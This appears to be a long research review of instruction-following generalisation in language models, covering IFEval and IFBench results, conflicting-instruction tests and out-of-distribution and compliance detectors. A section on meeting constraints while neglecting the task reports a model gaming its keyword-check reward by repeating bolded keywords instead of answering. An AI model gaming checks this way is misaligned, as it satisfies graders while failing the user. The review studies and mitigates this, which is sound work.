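The tuned models gained 15 to 28 points on IFBench, at least as many as on IFEval, although training covered all of IFEval's constraint types and none of IFBench's. Training on other constraints therefore taught them much of what they had lacked. On IFBench's constraints about words, TÜLU rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, still far below the 89% to 99% it reached on the main IFEval categories.

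How much carries over seems to depend heavily on the training recipe. In one experiment, the researchers trained the same starting model on the same prompts with GRPO and with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of one passing and one failing response. GRPO beat DPO by ten points on IFEval (89.7 to 79.7) but by only 1.3 points on IFBench (30.6 to 29.3). With 300 prompts, the standard error of a score near 30% is about 2.6 points, so the 1.3-point difference could easily be chance. A developer who compared the two methods only on IFEval would have greatly overestimated GRPO's advantage on new constraints.

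Many constraints contain a number that changes from prompt to prompt, such as the limit in "at most 15 sentences". Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested them on limits of 1 to 20, with similar splits for other constraints. IFEval accuracy was consistently lower than when the training and test ranges matched. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the matching range, and often better. So a model can learn a constraint and still be less reliable at values it was not trained on, which fits the failures on slightly altered word limits in IFEval++.

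The researchers also removed whole categories of constraint from training. Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered IFEval accuracy the most, while leaving out letter case or output format made almost no difference. TÜLU already met 94% of format constraints before this training, so it had little to gain from practising them. The overall score also depends on how common each category is in the benchmark. The results therefore don't establish that case and format skills transfer from other constraints. Reporting accuracy on the removed category alone would test this more clearly.

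Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints also produced higher scores on both benchmarks than training on prompts with up to three, even though no test prompt has more than three. When the researchers added between 5 and 25 of IFEval's constraint types to their own 29, IFEval scores were highest with all 25, but IFBench scores changed less.

### Why variety matters

These results favour varied training data, but real constraints differ in difficulty and vocabulary, and the models had already learned from much other text. Zhang, Wang and Charton avoided these complications by using an artificial task in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) and its follow-up, *ONLY-IF* (2024). Each instruction is a rule such as "replace *iss* with *art*", which the model applies to the first match in a string, so *mississippi* becomes *martissippi*.

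Researchers trained small models from scratch on a million examples each and varied how many different rules those examples covered. Models that saw fewer than 300 rules could never apply a new one, however many examples of each rule they had, while models that saw 1,000 or more always could, even with only a handful of examples per rule. The ability to apply new rules appeared abruptly at around 400 rules.

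A model trained on many rules that all followed one pattern, such as strings in which each letter repeats several times, could apply new rules of that kind but scored zero on less regular ones. Training on a mix of three such patterns let models handle unrestricted rules, as long as the training included more than 500 rules in total.

In another version, some rules matched nothing in the string, and the correct response was to copy it unchanged. Models that had seen few rules copied every string, so they got all the cases with no match right without having learned to apply any new rule. If half the test cases had been of this kind, these models would have scored 50%.

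The figure of 400 comes from a tiny model and an artificial task. Pretrained models evidently need fewer, since Pyatkin and colleagues improved performance on new constraints by training on at most 54 types. Variety also helps larger models. In the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a pretrained model, to apply algebraic identities. With the number of examples fixed at 50,000, covering more identities improved accuracy on new ones. But when they wanted a specialist, too much variety lowered accuracy. For a fixed number of examples, accuracy on harder problems in the specialty was highest with an intermediate mix of specialised and other rules.

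### Is it overfitting?

In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) report gains that seem to contradict the overfitting claim. They trained models on about 22,000 instructions with five broad types of constraint (length, keywords, format, content and style). Programs checked the first three types, the reasoning model QwQ-32B judged the other two, and the reward was the average of the two verdicts. After this training, an early version of TÜLU-3 rose from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval. It improved on most constraint types missing from the training data, though more on the types the data covered. The data contained only single-turn requests in English, yet accuracy on the third turn of multilingual conversations rose from 40.3% to 54.0%.

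However, the model may have already seen constraint types that are missing from this training set. Pyatkin and colleagues list TÜLU-3 among the models whose developers had already used synthetic data to improve instruction following. Peng and colleagues also measured these gains on IFEval, whose constraints developers know best. The "IFBench" in their paper is a different benchmark from the one described above, which they did not test on. In theirs, a judge has to choose the more compliant of two responses.

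Both groups' results are consistent with partial transfer, in which training on some constraints helps with others but leaves a model well short on hard new ones. The word "overfit" suggests more strongly that developers raised IFEval scores without much improving the general skill. That may be true of some models from 2025, but IFBench's difficulty makes it hard to say how many. Pyatkin and colleagues' training results also show that practice on IFEval-style constraints can improve the general skill considerably.

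### Meeting the constraint and neglecting the task

A program that counts keywords cannot check whether a response answers the question. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and requires the response to include certain keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The trained model wrote the keywords in bold, over and over.

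This was an extreme case of a general loss of performance. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses with those of a reference model, TÜLU's score fell by more than a third, from 33.5 to 21.3, though the paper calls the harm slight. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points.

To reduce the damage, the researchers added a reward model, which rates the response as a whole. If $V$ is the reward from the constraint checks and $S$ is the reward model's score, the final reward is

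$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7,\\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7,\\ V & \text{if } V \le 0. \end{cases}$$

The cut-off of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. A string of keywords that passes the checks receives a reward 1.5 lower than a proper answer that also passes them. With this reward, AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6 and IFEval accuracy was still 86.1. But IFBench accuracy was only 30, compared with 44.6 for training on the checks alone and 25.5 before this training. The model therefore lost about three quarters of the gain on new constraints. It may also have had less training, so the reward might not be responsible for the whole loss.

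Peng and colleagues saw no comparable decline. Their TÜLU model rose from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval, although its starting version had much more room to improve. Their judge of content and style appears to have been important. On CFBench, a broader benchmark of constraints, the score was 63% before training, 72% after training with the full reward, and 59% when they rewarded only the constraints that programs could check.

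### Doing the task and ignoring the instruction

The opposite failure is harder to notice because the response looks right. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) raised this possibility early on. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on a large collection of tasks, but reduced the descriptions of classification tasks to a list of possible labels and removed the descriptions of other tasks entirely. The model did almost as well on new tasks as one trained on the full descriptions.

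They also compared the tuned model with random guessing among the permitted labels. With one training example per task, tuning raised exact-match accuracy on classification from 12.8% to 43%, while random guessing scored 42.6%. Most of the improvement came from learning to answer with a valid label, which the untuned model did only 27% of the time.

These findings concern small models and brief training. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, clearly above guessing. Alpaca, a model tuned on more varied instructions, did use the descriptions: when Kung and Peng removed them, its score on tasks that required writing text fell from 44.4 to 34.8. Still, a benchmark cannot show whether a model followed an instruction if the model would have given the same answer without it.

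Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, dealt with this by giving models instructions that conflict with the usual task. They asked for an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, the opposite of a text's true sentiment, or twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. Let $y$ be the true answer, $\hat{y}^{\text{s}}$ the model's answer to the standard instruction and $\hat{y}^{\text{ns}}$ its answer to the conflicting one. Their instruction-following failure rate is

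$$\text{IFFR} = P(\hat{y}^{\text{ns}} = y \mid \hat{y}^{\text{s}} = y).$$

The measure is the share of questions on which a model repeats the true answer after being asked for something else. It counts only questions that the model answers correctly under the standard instruction. The experiments covered five Qwen3.5 models, with three wordings of each instruction. The table shows average results for school reading comprehension (RACE), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes).

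| Parameters | RACE accuracy | RACE IFFR | ARC accuracy | ARC IFFR | Reviews accuracy | Reviews IFFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.2% | 95.7% | 65.0% | 79.8% | 82.5% | 93.6% |
| 2 billion | 81.1% | 98.0% | 80.3% | 92.1% | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| 4 billion | 90.6% | 80.7% | 91.7% | 36.1% | 89.1% | 36.8% |
| 9 billion | 92.8% | 25.1% | 94.5% | 20.1% | 90.4% | 49.9% |
| 27 billion | 95.0% | 4.2% | 97.5% | 0.5% | 92.0% | 8.6% |

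In these tests, a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it follows instructions. The 4-billion-parameter model is only about four points less accurate on RACE than the largest, yet it ignores the conflicting instruction on four questions in five, compared with one in 24 for the largest. The failure rate generally falls with size, but unevenly. On the two multiple-choice sets in the table, it rises between the first two models, and on film reviews the 9-billion-parameter model does worse than the one half its size. On one of the three arithmetic datasets, the largest model returned the undoubled answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter model. Results also depend on wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points across the three wordings for the 4-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge.

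IFFR is not corrected for chance. A model that picked at random would have an IFFR of 25% on four-option questions and 50% on two-way sentiment, so the 9-billion-parameter model's results on RACE and film reviews are what random choice would give. In arithmetic, an IFFR of zero does not mean that the model doubled the answer, because any number other than the original answer gives the same score.

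Small models may be failing because they had no chance to reason before answering, rather than because they disregarded the instruction. Farajidizaji and Raina turned off the models' reasoning mode and compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels as the first word, much like the scoring that Hua and colleagues criticised. The model had to find the right answer and then choose a different one in a single step. Some models might comply if they could work through the question first. A deployer who needs a one-letter answer from a small model would still see the same failures.

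### Does reasoning first help?

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tests larger models on 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, that go against habits learned in training. Examples include requests for code without comments, sentences with a set number of typos, and ten pieces of advice with no list or paragraph breaks. Language models grade the responses. After tuning, these graders agreed with human experts on 98% of test cases. The developers do not claim that people often make such requests, and they compare the benchmark to an IQ test.

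OpenAI's o3 scored highest in English, with 75.7%. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which answers without reasoning first, ranked fifth on IFEval but fifteenth here, with 40.3%. The version that reasons before answering scored 54.2% in English. In Chinese, it scored 70.6%, compared with 43.3% for the Instruct version.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, found the opposite on the ordinary IFEval, where prompting models to reason step by step lowered the scores of 13 out of 14. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 lost less than a point each. The researchers read the affected responses and found that reasoning helped with strict formats and unusual requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model planned its content and overlooked a word limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule. The models also paid less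 attention to the words of the constraint after reasoning, which Li and colleagues suggest may partly explain the losses.

The two findings fit together if reasoning mainly helps a model override a habit. In *Inverse IFEval*, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B gained most on requests for deliberately wrong answers, scoring 58.4% in English, compared with 21.9% for the other version. But it did far worse on questions with a hidden mistake, scoring 5.9% against 34.8%. In one such question, two workshops assemble 1,520 televisions in 20 days, but the answer options run from 1,516 to 1,519, and the model is supposed to point this out. The same reversal appears in Chinese, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one small set of questions.

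Pyatkin and colleagues' training results also fit this account. In all three model families, the base models they trained to reason before answering scored higher on IFBench and lower on IFEval than the tuned models. They credit the reasoning, but the starting models also differed.

Reasoning on every request is therefore a poor default for simple constraints. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether the model should reason on each request, and it recovered much of the loss that reasoning caused on IFEval. However, 10 of the 13 models in their results table scored higher without any reasoning than with the classifier.

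## Out-of-distribution detectors built for text classifiers

If a model does worse on requests unlike its training data, a deployer might try to detect those requests and decline them or pass them to a person. Researchers first built such detectors mainly for classifiers. "Unlike the training data" has a fairly clear meaning for a text classifier, because it has a fixed list of labels and a training set that its owner can inspect. The meaning is less clear for a general assistant, which has no such list and whose deployer usually cannot see its training data.

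### How the main scores work

The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. A classifier gives each label $k$ a probability $p(y=k \mid x)$ for the input $x$, and the score is the largest of them,

$$s(x) = \max_k\, p(y=k \mid x).$$

A low score marks the input as unfamiliar. The method assumes that a classifier becomes less confident as inputs move away from its training data. It requires a fixed set of labels but no access to the training data.

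Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the training examples in the model's feature space, the space of its hidden states. A researcher runs the training examples through the model and records one hidden state $z$ for each. From these the researcher computes the mean $\mu_c$ for each label $c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the features vary, separately and together. The distance for a new input is

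$$D(x) = \min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ puts the features on a common scale. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 in the training data and another, unrelated to it, has a standard deviation of 10. An input five units from the nearest mean has a distance of 25 if it differs along the first feature and 0.25 if it differs along the second. The formula assumes that each label's examples form an elliptical cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape.

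A language model trained on the familiar text offers another score, because it gives every text a probability. For a text of $T$ tokens, the usual measure is perplexity,

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right),$$

which is high when the model gives the words low probability. This requires no labels, but it assumes that unfamiliar text is improbable text, and often it isn't. The total probability of a text, without the averaging, favours short texts, because every extra token multiplies in another number below one. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, treated long newsgroup posts as familiar and short film reviews as unfamiliar. Raw likelihood from a Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 0.008, so it almost always ranked the reviews as the more familiar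 texts.

Their remedy was to compare two models, the base model and a version tuned on the familiar text:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(x)}.$$

Length lowers both probabilities, so its effect largely cancels in their ratio. The ratio then mainly reflects how much tuning raised the text's probability, and a high ratio means tuning raised it little. On the newsgroup test, AUROC rose from 0.008 to 1.000.

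By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible test would divide the input's true probability among unfamiliar inputs by its true probability among familiar ones. The distribution of unfamiliar inputs is unknown, so the method uses the base model instead, which amounts to assuming that unfamiliar inputs look like ordinary language. The ratio did worse than raw likelihood on spam text messages (0.866 against 0.960), which often contain deliberate misspellings, but far better on a set of spam emails (0.991 against 0.721).

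### Background shift, semantic shift and the case left out

The best score depends on how the input has changed. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) distinguishes background shift from semantic shift. In a background shift, the features that change are unrelated to the label. For example, book reviews contain "book" where film reviews contain "movie", but "beautifully" signals praise in both. In a semantic shift, the features that determine the label change, usually because the input belongs to a class absent from training, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers.

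A short calculation shows why confidence should miss background shift. Split an input into semantic features $s$ and background features $b$, and assume that $b$ is independent of both $s$ and the label. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(y \mid s,b) = \frac{p(s \mid y)\,p(b)\,p(y)}{p(s)\,p(b)} = \frac{p(s \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(s)}.$$

The background cancels out of an ideal classifier's prediction, so the classifier is equally confident about a book review and a film review with the same words of praise. Perplexity depends on every word, so it can reflect the change of subject.

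Arora and colleagues tested this with two small models of similar size, a RoBERTa classifier for confidence and GPT-2 for perplexity, both tuned on the familiar data. For background shift, they used pairs of sentiment or inference datasets from different sources, and perplexity did better on 11 of the 12. With film reviews as the familiar data and Yelp business reviews as the new data, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.575 for confidence. For new classes, confidence did better on both pairs, with AUROCs of 0.789 against 0.602 on news topics and 0.888 against 0.754 on Wikipedia categories.

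Neither perplexity nor confidence reliably detected artificially altered inputs. One test set adds the phrase "and true is true" five times to ordinary inference examples. Language models give repetitive text a high probability, so perplexity had an AUROC of 0.196, well below chance, while confidence was close to chance at 0.516.

The experiments left out task shift, such as sending a sentence-inference question to a model built to sort texts. Arora and colleagues reasoned that this is less likely in practice because users often know what a model is for. That reasoning is sensible for classifiers, but a general assistant has no single purpose. Users set the task in each request, and one conversation can move from translating a letter to checking a sum. The reasoning partly applies when a deployer offers the assistant for only one job, such as booking flights, but the underlying model will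 usually still attempt whatever else a customer asks.

The distinction between background and semantic features also depends on a fixed task. Whether a review says "movie" or "book" is a background feature when the task is to judge sentiment, but a semantic one when the task is to sort reviews by subject. With an assistant, the instruction determines which words matter, so a developer cannot decide in advance which features a detector may ignore.

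### What fine-tuning does to distance scores

Mahalanobis distance depends on which model supplies the hidden states. In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning it as a classifier. They ran four tests with new classes and four with text from new sources (background shift, which they call non-semantic shift). Fine-tuning improved detection of new classes but worsened detection of background shift.

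Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, found that RoBERTa without any fine-tuning was nearly perfect at detecting text from another domain. With newsgroup posts as the familiar data, its AUROC was at least 0.99 against each of seven other datasets. In another test, where the new classes came from the same news source as the familiar ones, it was barely better than chance.

| Test (AUROC of Mahalanobis distance) | Untuned RoBERTa | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
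|---|---|---|
| Chen: same classes, new source (average of four) | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Chen: new classes, same source (average of four) | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Uppaal: newsgroup posts, then inference questions | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Uppaal: long film reviews, then short ones | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Uppaal: news topics, then other news topics | 0.55 | 0.88 |

The results agree when the tests are matched, and much of the apparent conflict comes from different uses of the term "semantic shift". Chen and colleagues use it for new classes within one dataset, while Uppaal and colleagues also apply it to pairs of different datasets, where the source of the text changes too. According to Uppaal and colleagues, text from each domain forms its own cluster in an untuned model. Fine-tuning then splits the training domain into clusters by class, and text from other domains falls between them.

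Chen and colleagues traced the detector's decline to the loss of general features that a classifier doesn't need. As they fine-tuned RoBERTa on short film reviews, they trained probes at successive checkpoints to recover sentence length and word order from its hidden states. The probes' accuracy fell along with the detector's. Length was an important clue here because the familiar reviews averaged 19 tokens and the unfamiliar ones 230.

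That also means some of the near-perfect results come from easy comparisons. When the threshold let through 95% of familiar inputs, untuned RoBERTa missed under 2% of the unfamiliar film reviews in either direction. Between tweets and Wikipedia comments, it missed 44% in one direction and 74% in the other. The larger version of RoBERTa did worse than the smaller one, missing an average of 59% of unfamiliar inputs over the four new-source tests, compared with 30%.

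Chen and colleagues also tested the case that Arora and colleagues had excluded, in which the unfamiliar inputs come from other tasks, such as translation and question classification. At the same threshold, with newsgroup posts as the familiar data, untuned distance missed 0.01% of these inputs, fine-tuned distance 16% and confidence 50%. With short film reviews as the familiar data, the figures were 36%, 49% and 70%. Averaging the two distances on a common scale reduced the misses for film reviews to 26%, the best result in the comparison. However, the source of the text changed along with the task in all these tests, so they don't show that any of the scores responds to the task itself. With an assistant, the task can change while most of the text stays the same, as when a user asks for a summary of an email and then for a count of its verbs.

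### Larger models and generated text

*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the tests on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, which are far larger than RoBERTa and GPT-2. Without any tuning, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC above 0.99 across domains at every size. For new kinds of banking request, its AUROC ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 and was highest for the largest model. The AUROC of confidence scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across domains and did not improve steadily with model size. Because these models have no classification layer, the paper measured confidence as the probability of the first token of each label's name. An untuned model may be unlikely to produce a label name at all, which could explain part of the poor results. The study shows that distance scores work on larger models, but it tested only base models,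 so it doesn't show how well the scores work after instruction tuning.

Summaries and translations have no labels to be confident about. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of an input or an output and fitted a single cloud to the training examples. They then subtracted the distance from a second cloud, fitted to general web text:

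$$\text{RMD}(z) = D_{\text{training}}(z) - D_{\text{web}}(z).$$

This relative distance is negative when a text lies closer to the training domain than to the web at large.

A summariser tuned on BBC articles was tested on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. One common failure was to output "All images are copyrighted" as the summary of a CNN article. Perplexity did not detect the shift. Its AUROC was 0.42, which means the model tended to be slightly more confident about the unfamiliar articles. Relative distance reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the inputs and 0.96 on the outputs.

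Refusing every unfamiliar article would discard good summaries, so Ren and colleagues also tried to predict quality and withhold only the worst outputs, which they call selective generation. People rated summaries from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each measure's scores with these ratings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and near 0 for unrelated ones. Perplexity had a correlation of 0.26 on BBC articles but only 0.07 on dialogues. Across four datasets combined, the correlation was 0.30 for perplexity, 0.39 for relative distance on the outputs, and 0.42 for the sum of the two measures' percentile ranks.

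Distance seems to help mostly by separating the datasets. On BBC articles alone, its correlation with summary quality was 0.05. It can therefore help a deployer withhold summaries of dialogues, which this model handles badly, but it is little use for finding bad summaries within one familiar source. A percentile rank also depends on the other documents in the batch, so the same article would get a different combined score in a different batch.

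### Scoring the answer instead of the question

Users' questions are often short, which leaves a likelihood ratio little text to work with. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a specialised model answer first and scored the answer. When they asked MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 tuned on mathematics, whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, it calculated 60% of 50 states and answered 30. Such a strange answer may be a clearer sign of an unfamiliar question than the question itself.

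They computed the ratio for the question, for the answer alone, and for the answer given the question. The table shows the AUROC of each ratio for two of their models.

| Model and familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions | Question | Answer alone | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath, competition mathematics | Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| MetaMath, competition mathematics | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
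| MetaMath, competition mathematics | Everyday physics (PIQA) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| law-chat, case law | Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| law-chat, case law | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| law-chat, case law | Everyday physics (PIQA) | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.005 |

The paper describes the answer-alone ratio as consistently the best, but the answer-given-question ratio beats it every time for the mathematics model. The answer-alone ratio's real advantage is that it never falls below chance, whereas the answer-given-question ratio is almost perfect on the PIQA questions with one model and almost perfectly backwards with the other.

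A possible reason is that the tuned model wrote the answers. The logarithm of the answer-given-question ratio is therefore, on average, minus the KL divergence between the tuned and base models' answers to that question, so the score flags questions on which tuning changed the answers least. This works if tuning mostly affects answers in the specialist's own field, but the order reverses if tuning distorts answers to other questions even more. A deployer would have to test the detector on questions from inside and outside that field to know which case applies.

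### Mathematical reasoning

Distance scores work especially poorly on mathematics, where very different problems can share symbols and even answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that 1 + 3 and the integral of $x$ from 1 to 3 both equal 4. When they compared embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts), "2+3+4=?" was more similar to an expression in powers of $x$ and $y$ (0.83) than to "8-0+9=?" (0.65).

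When Llama2-7B was tuned on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, Mahalanobis distance detected similar problems from five other sets with an average AUROC of 0.60 for the inputs and 0.44 for the outputs. The averages were much higher with GPT2-XL, an older and smaller model, at 0.83 and 0.79, so static embeddings don't always fail on mathematics.

Wang and colleagues' alternative follows the hidden state as it passes through the model. At each layer $l$ they average the hidden states of the output tokens to get $y_l$, and compute its Mahalanobis distance $f(y_l)$ from the training examples at that layer. The score is the average change in distance from one layer to the next,

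$$S = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\bigl|f(y_l)-f(y_{l-1})\bigr|,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. They had noticed that Llama's hidden states kept changing after about the 20th of its 32 layers on unfamiliar problems, but soon settled down on familiar ones. Two problems can end near the same point, because both answers are numbers, and still take different routes to it.

The trajectory score raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.93 on the similar word problems, and from 0.86 (the best alternative) to 0.99 on harder problems in algebra, geometry and other fields. But when it was set to catch 95% of the similar word problems, it also flagged 28% of the familiar ones.

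The researchers also tested fixed thresholds, which caught 90% of the similar problems on average and 74% in the worst set. But they chose each threshold using a sample of the same unfamiliar problems, which a deployer would not have, and the percentages don't account for false positives. MultiArith is also small, with 600 problems, 240 of which served as the familiar test set.

### In distribution relative to what?

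Whether an input counts as out of distribution depends on the sample that researchers choose as their reference. Wang and colleagues treat the mathematical datasets GSM8K and MATH as out of distribution, while Zhang and colleagues treat them as in distribution. Both choices are reasonable, because Wang and colleagues tuned their models on simpler arithmetic and Zhang and colleagues used MetaMath, a model specialized for mathematics.

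Uppaal and colleagues define "out of distribution" relative to the dataset for the task at hand, not the text on which RoBERTa was pretrained. Under this rule, a review that the model saw in pretraining can still be out of distribution. Wang and colleagues worried that Llama 2's undisclosed pretraining data might have included their test problems. They adopted another rule, taken from earlier work, that a dataset is out of distribution if it exceeds the base model's capabilities, and ran preliminary tests to check that theirs qualified.

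The two rules give different answers for problems that look unlike the tuning data but that the base model can already solve. Under the capability rule, a dataset moves into distribution as models improve, even if its contents stay the same. The rule also defines unfamiliar inputs as ones the model handles badly, so researchers cannot use it to test whether unfamiliarity causes failure.

Uppaal's rule is easier to apply to an assistant, but only if the deployer supplies the reference sample. Deployers usually cannot access the developer's pretraining text and instruction data, so they would have to use their own past traffic. A detector fitted to that traffic can show whether a request resembles earlier ones, but not whether it is new to the model, which may have been trained on thousands like it.

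### Unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well

A detector that perfectly identifies unfamiliar inputs may still be poor at predicting which inputs a classifier will get wrong. Arora and colleagues measured both how well perplexity identified each new dataset and how accurately the classifier labelled it.

| Familiar data | New data | AUROC of perplexity | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on new data |
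|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.987 | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.989 | 98.2% | 88.9% |
| Inference questions (RTE) | Inference questions (SNLI) | 0.812 | 75.1% | 82.0% |
| Inference questions (SNLI) | Inference questions (RTE) | 0.946 | 90.1% | 67.5% |

Perplexity identified the new reviews equally well in the first two rows, although accuracy rose slightly in one and fell by more than nine points in the other. Where accuracy rose, rejecting every unfamiliar input would have discarded answers that were right 94% of the time. Arora and colleagues suggest that adapting the model to new domains may be a better response to background shift than detecting it. Chen and colleagues defend rejection where mistakes have serious consequences, because accuracy tends to drop on unfamiliar inputs. The SNLI classifier's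 23-point fall on RTE supports their view, but the size of the drop varies too much between datasets to be predicted from unfamiliarity alone.

Ren and colleagues found a similar case in translation. None of their scores identified legal documents as out of distribution, with AUROCs of about 0.5 or below. The detectors had failed by the usual standard, but accepting these documents was the right decision because the model translated them well. Nearly half of the documents' distinct words also appeared in a sample of the model's training data.

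Wang and colleagues compared their trajectory score with whether the model's answer was correct and found rank correlations of about 0.16, which is weak but roughly double the best of the older scores. Even an ideal score could not reach 1, because a right-or-wrong label produces many ties. Still, the trajectory score separates two sets of problems with an AUROC of 0.93, so it carries much less information about which answers are wrong than about which set a problem belongs to.

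Models also fail on inputs that look familiar, as Qwen3-8B did when Dong and colleagues slightly raised the word limit in a prompt. A detector based on distance or perplexity would probably give almost the same score to the prompt before and after such a change.

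## Predicting whether a model will follow an instruction

A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares a request with a reference sample and doesn't use the model's past mistakes. A more direct approach is to train a detector on examples of the model following and breaking its instructions. In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025) looked in the model's internal state, before it had written anything, for a sign of whether it would follow its instructions. In *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared ways of judging a response after the model had written it.

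### Five instruction types and the same 100 tasks

IFEval pairs each instruction type with its own tasks, about 20 per type. If one type came mostly with résumés, a probe trained on that type's successes and failures might learn features of résumés instead of features that predict whether the model will follow the instruction. To prevent this, Heo and colleagues built IFEval-simple, which pairs each of five instruction types with the same 100 tasks. The five types require the model to include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a word a minimum number of times, include a minimum number of placeholders in square brackets, or end with an exact phrase. The details are adapted to each task, so a résumé has to include "skills", "technology" and "career", while a joke about programmers has to include "humor", "code" and "life".

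This design lets a researcher change the task and keep the instruction type, or the reverse. To test unseen tasks, the researchers trained a linear probe on 70 tasks and tested it on the other 30. To test unseen instruction types, they trained on four types and tested on the fifth. They used two Llama 2 chat models from 2023, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Phi-3-mini from 2024. The probe read the hidden state after the model had processed the whole prompt, just before it responded. The table gives the probe's AUROC at an early layer. The last column is a comparison figure, explained below.

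| Model | Unseen tasks | Unseen instruction types | Knowing only the instruction type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

The probe ranked requests fairly well on unseen tasks but hardly at all on unseen instruction types. Later layers gave similar results, except at Phi-3's last layer, where the score on unseen tasks dropped to 0.65.

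Heo and colleagues conclude that models may "know" in advance whether they will comply, but that no single direction in the hidden state represents compliance with every kind of instruction. In the submitted paper, a page of which is reproduced in their slides, *Do LLMs know internally when they follow or do not follow instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2025), they claimed that the direction captures "a fundamental aspect of instruction adherence". In the published version, they replaced that claim with a statement that the direction does not generalise to unseen instruction types.

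### Does the probe only recognise the instruction?

Even the result on unseen tasks may be weaker than it looks, because a probe could score well on new tasks just by recognising which of the five instruction types a prompt contains. The types differ greatly in difficulty. Llama-2-7B included the required keywords 79% of the time but avoided the forbidden ones only 19% of the time. The low second figure is unsurprising, since one task is to write a software engineer's résumé without the words "resume", "software" or "engineer".

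The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Let $s_i$ be the success rate for type $i$, with equally many prompts of each type. A detector that gives every prompt its type's success rate has

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\sum_i s_i\Bigl(\sum_{j:\,s_j<s_i}(1-s_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-s_i)\Bigr)}{\sum_i s_i \,\sum_i (1-s_i)}.$$

If a model follows one type of request 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, the formula gives 0.80, even though the detector cannot distinguish between requests of the same type. The last column of the table applies the formula to the success rates that Heo and colleagues report for IFEval-simple. For all four models, a detector using only the type would have scored slightly higher than the probe.

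The comparison is fair only if the researchers pooled the five instruction types when they computed AUROC on unseen tasks, which the paper does not specify. If they did, the result is not evidence that the probe can predict which of two keyword requests will fail. In the test on unseen types, the probe could not use instruction type as a shortcut because every test prompt had the same type, and it performed close to chance.

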